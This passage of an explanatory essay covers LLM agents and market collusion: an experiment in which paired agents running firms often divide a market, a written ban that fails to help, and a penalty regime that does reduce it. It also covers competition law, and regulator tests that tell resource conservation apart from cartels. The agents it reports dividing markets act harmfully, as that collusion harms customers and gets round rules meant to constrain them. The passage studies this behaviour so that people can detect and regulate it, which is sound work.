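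Real markets are less uniform. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies cover only two firms, while collusion is harder with more firms in both theory and laboratory experiments. Restraint in using a shared resource also gets harder as firms join, so peer enforcement works best in the same settings where collusion is easiest, such as two drone companies in one suburb.

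### Penalties for LLM agents that divide a market

A company might try to prevent collusion by telling its agent not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this with enforced rules. Two agents each ran a firm and decided how much of two goods to produce. Left alone, such agents often divide the market, with each firm dominating one good.

In some runs, the instructions included a written ban on collusion. In others, the firms faced published rules and penalties. Software checked each round's output for warning signs, such as one firm producing most of a good. It issued a warning first, then fines that rose from 35 to 100 per cent of the round's profit, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms could work their way back to good standing. Each row below covers 90 runs with small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI:

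| Rules | Runs with severe market division | Runs with strong or severe division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban only | 44% | 69% |
| Published rules with penalties | 6% | 24% |

The ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it. The penalties worked for every pairing of models, but the software had to use them constantly, imposing 427 fines and at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of copies did, so buying agents from different suppliers may not protect customers.

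These results probably overstate what the rules did for customers. The collusion score was based on much the same signs that triggered the penalties, so agents could improve their score by avoiding those signs. The score also measures who produced what, not what customers paid. Dividing production can even be useful. Two drone companies that keep to separate corridors to avoid congestion would look just like two firms dividing up a market. The firms in this experiment shared no resource, and the fishing agents in GovSim had no customers, so neither experiment tests agents that could collude under cover of protecting a resource.

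### What competition law allows

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty and section 1 of the US Sherman Act both forbid agreements between firms that restrict competition. A firm that watches its rivals and responds on its own normally breaks neither law. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm's independent decision to use pricing software would be legal in most jurisdictions, even if high prices followed. An agent that independently slows down when a server is busy should be at least as safe legally.

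Exchanging plans is riskier. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging intended prices or output is generally unlawful, whatever the effects, and a firm is responsible for what its algorithm does, much as it is for what an employee does. American courts usually weigh the effects of an exchange, unless it is part of a price-fixing agreement.

US agencies once offered a safe zone for surveys of competitors, written for health care but widely used elsewhere. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party, use data at least three months old, and base each figure on at least five firms, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

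A third party can become the means of collusion. Clark and Ershov describe "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which firms never contact one another but all send their data to the same software company. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. RealPage would have to stop using landlords' private data to recommend rents to their rivals, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old.

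Old data are much less useful for protecting a resource, since last year's flight plan can't prevent a collision today. A better solution is to let the third party see fresh data but limit what it sends back. Sea State, the company that monitored the pollock fleet, told boats which areas to avoid. A corridor manager could tell each operator whether its route was free, without recommending a delivery fee or revealing how many flights a rival had planned. If there were only two operators, even the total number of flights would reveal the rival's number.

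The EU guidelines also include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which include agreements to limit the use of natural resources. An agreement that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings real benefits, goes no further than necessary, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits and leaves some competition in place. In the fishing example, buyers are no worse off with 16 boats than with 64, so a cartel that cut straight from 64 to 16 could claim that it hadn't harmed them. But 29 boats would be few enough to rebuild the stock, so cutting below 29 goes further than necessary.

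The guidelines describe a safer route for shared sustainability standards. Participation must be voluntary and open to every competitor, the firms may exchange only the information they need, and later entrants must have fair access. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together have no more than 20 per cent of the market.

The United States has no comparable general provision, but a government can impose the limit itself. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to support prices, because the state had imposed it. The Yates firms were therefore sensible to seek state enforcement, although the ruling also shows that official approval doesn't guarantee conservation. An outside limit is more reassuring when a regulator bases it on the condition of the resource and firms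 decide only how to divide it. In 1997 the Justice Department said it wouldn't challenge a plan by whiting companies to divide a catch whose total the government had already set.

### Keeping newcomers out

An agreement can harm new firms as well as customers by shutting them out, but its members have a serious argument for doing so. Suppose two firms sharing the resource in the original example each limit themselves to 3 units, and then a third firm arrives. The newcomer does best by taking 3 as well. Each member's earnings then fall from 18 to 9, which is what each of the three firms would earn without any agreement. Members who expect this have no reason to hold back in the first place.

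This is roughly what happened at the Oklahoma City oil field, where the early producers agreed to limit drilling. As the field spread under small town lots, 57 more firms arrived between December 1929 and February 1932, and 45 of them had fewer than five wells. Libecap and Wiggins report that so many new firms made the private limits unworkable, and the larger firms turned to the state for help.

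But a closed group also keeps out firms that could make better use of the resource. If the newcomer's figure is 16 instead of 12, it could earn 64 with 8 units, while the two members earn 36 together. Basing shares on past use, or letting whoever files first keep an air corridor, has this effect even when nobody intends it. At Chignik, two fishers outside the cooperative went to court and got it shut down.

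Tradable quotas can maintain the limit while still letting new firms in. The newcomer would earn 60 with the members' 6 units, so it could buy their quotas for any price between 36 and 60, and total use would stay within the limit. But if the firms also compete for customers, the members may refuse a good offer because the buyer would win their customers too. An authority could prevent this by taking back a small part of every quota each year and auctioning it to any bidder. The members would be less certain of keeping their quotas, so the part taken back would have to be small enough that limiting their use was still profitable.

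### Telling conservation from a cartel

The best evidence of whether a limit is collusive comes from times when demand changes but the resource doesn't, or the reverse. If a recession halves the demand for deliveries, a corridor can still hold 40 drones, so operators that want only to avoid congestion have no reason to lower the limit, but a cartel does. When a fish stock recovers, a conservation agreement should let boats catch more, while a cartel would try to keep the old limit. Firms could make this easier to judge by publishing in advance a rule that ties the limit to an independent measurement of the resource. The Texas commission's limits would have failed this test because they followed forecasts of demand.

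Prices can also help an investigator tell protection from collusion, but only once the resource has had time to recover. In the fishing example, cutting the number of boats from 64 to 40 raised the price only until the stock recovered. A server or corridor needs no recovery time, and a lasting price rise while capacity stands idle is hard to justify. It is also suspicious if members refuse offers for their quotas that exceed what they could earn by using them, or if they limit sales that don't draw on the resource at all. For example, fishing companies that agreed to sell less farmed salmon could hardly claim to be protecting the wild stock.

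A regulator can test software agents before firms use them, which it could not do with the oil companies. Clark and Ershov suggest running pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flagging those that punish price cuts. An agent that protects a resource may also need to punish rivals, so the test would have to establish what triggers the punishment. Fish and colleagues' method of resetting a simulation could do this. The regulator would run the agents until they propose a limit, then rerun that round twice, once with higher customer demand and the same stock, and once with the original demand and a smaller stock. Agents that were protecting the resource would change their proposal mainly when the stock was smaller.
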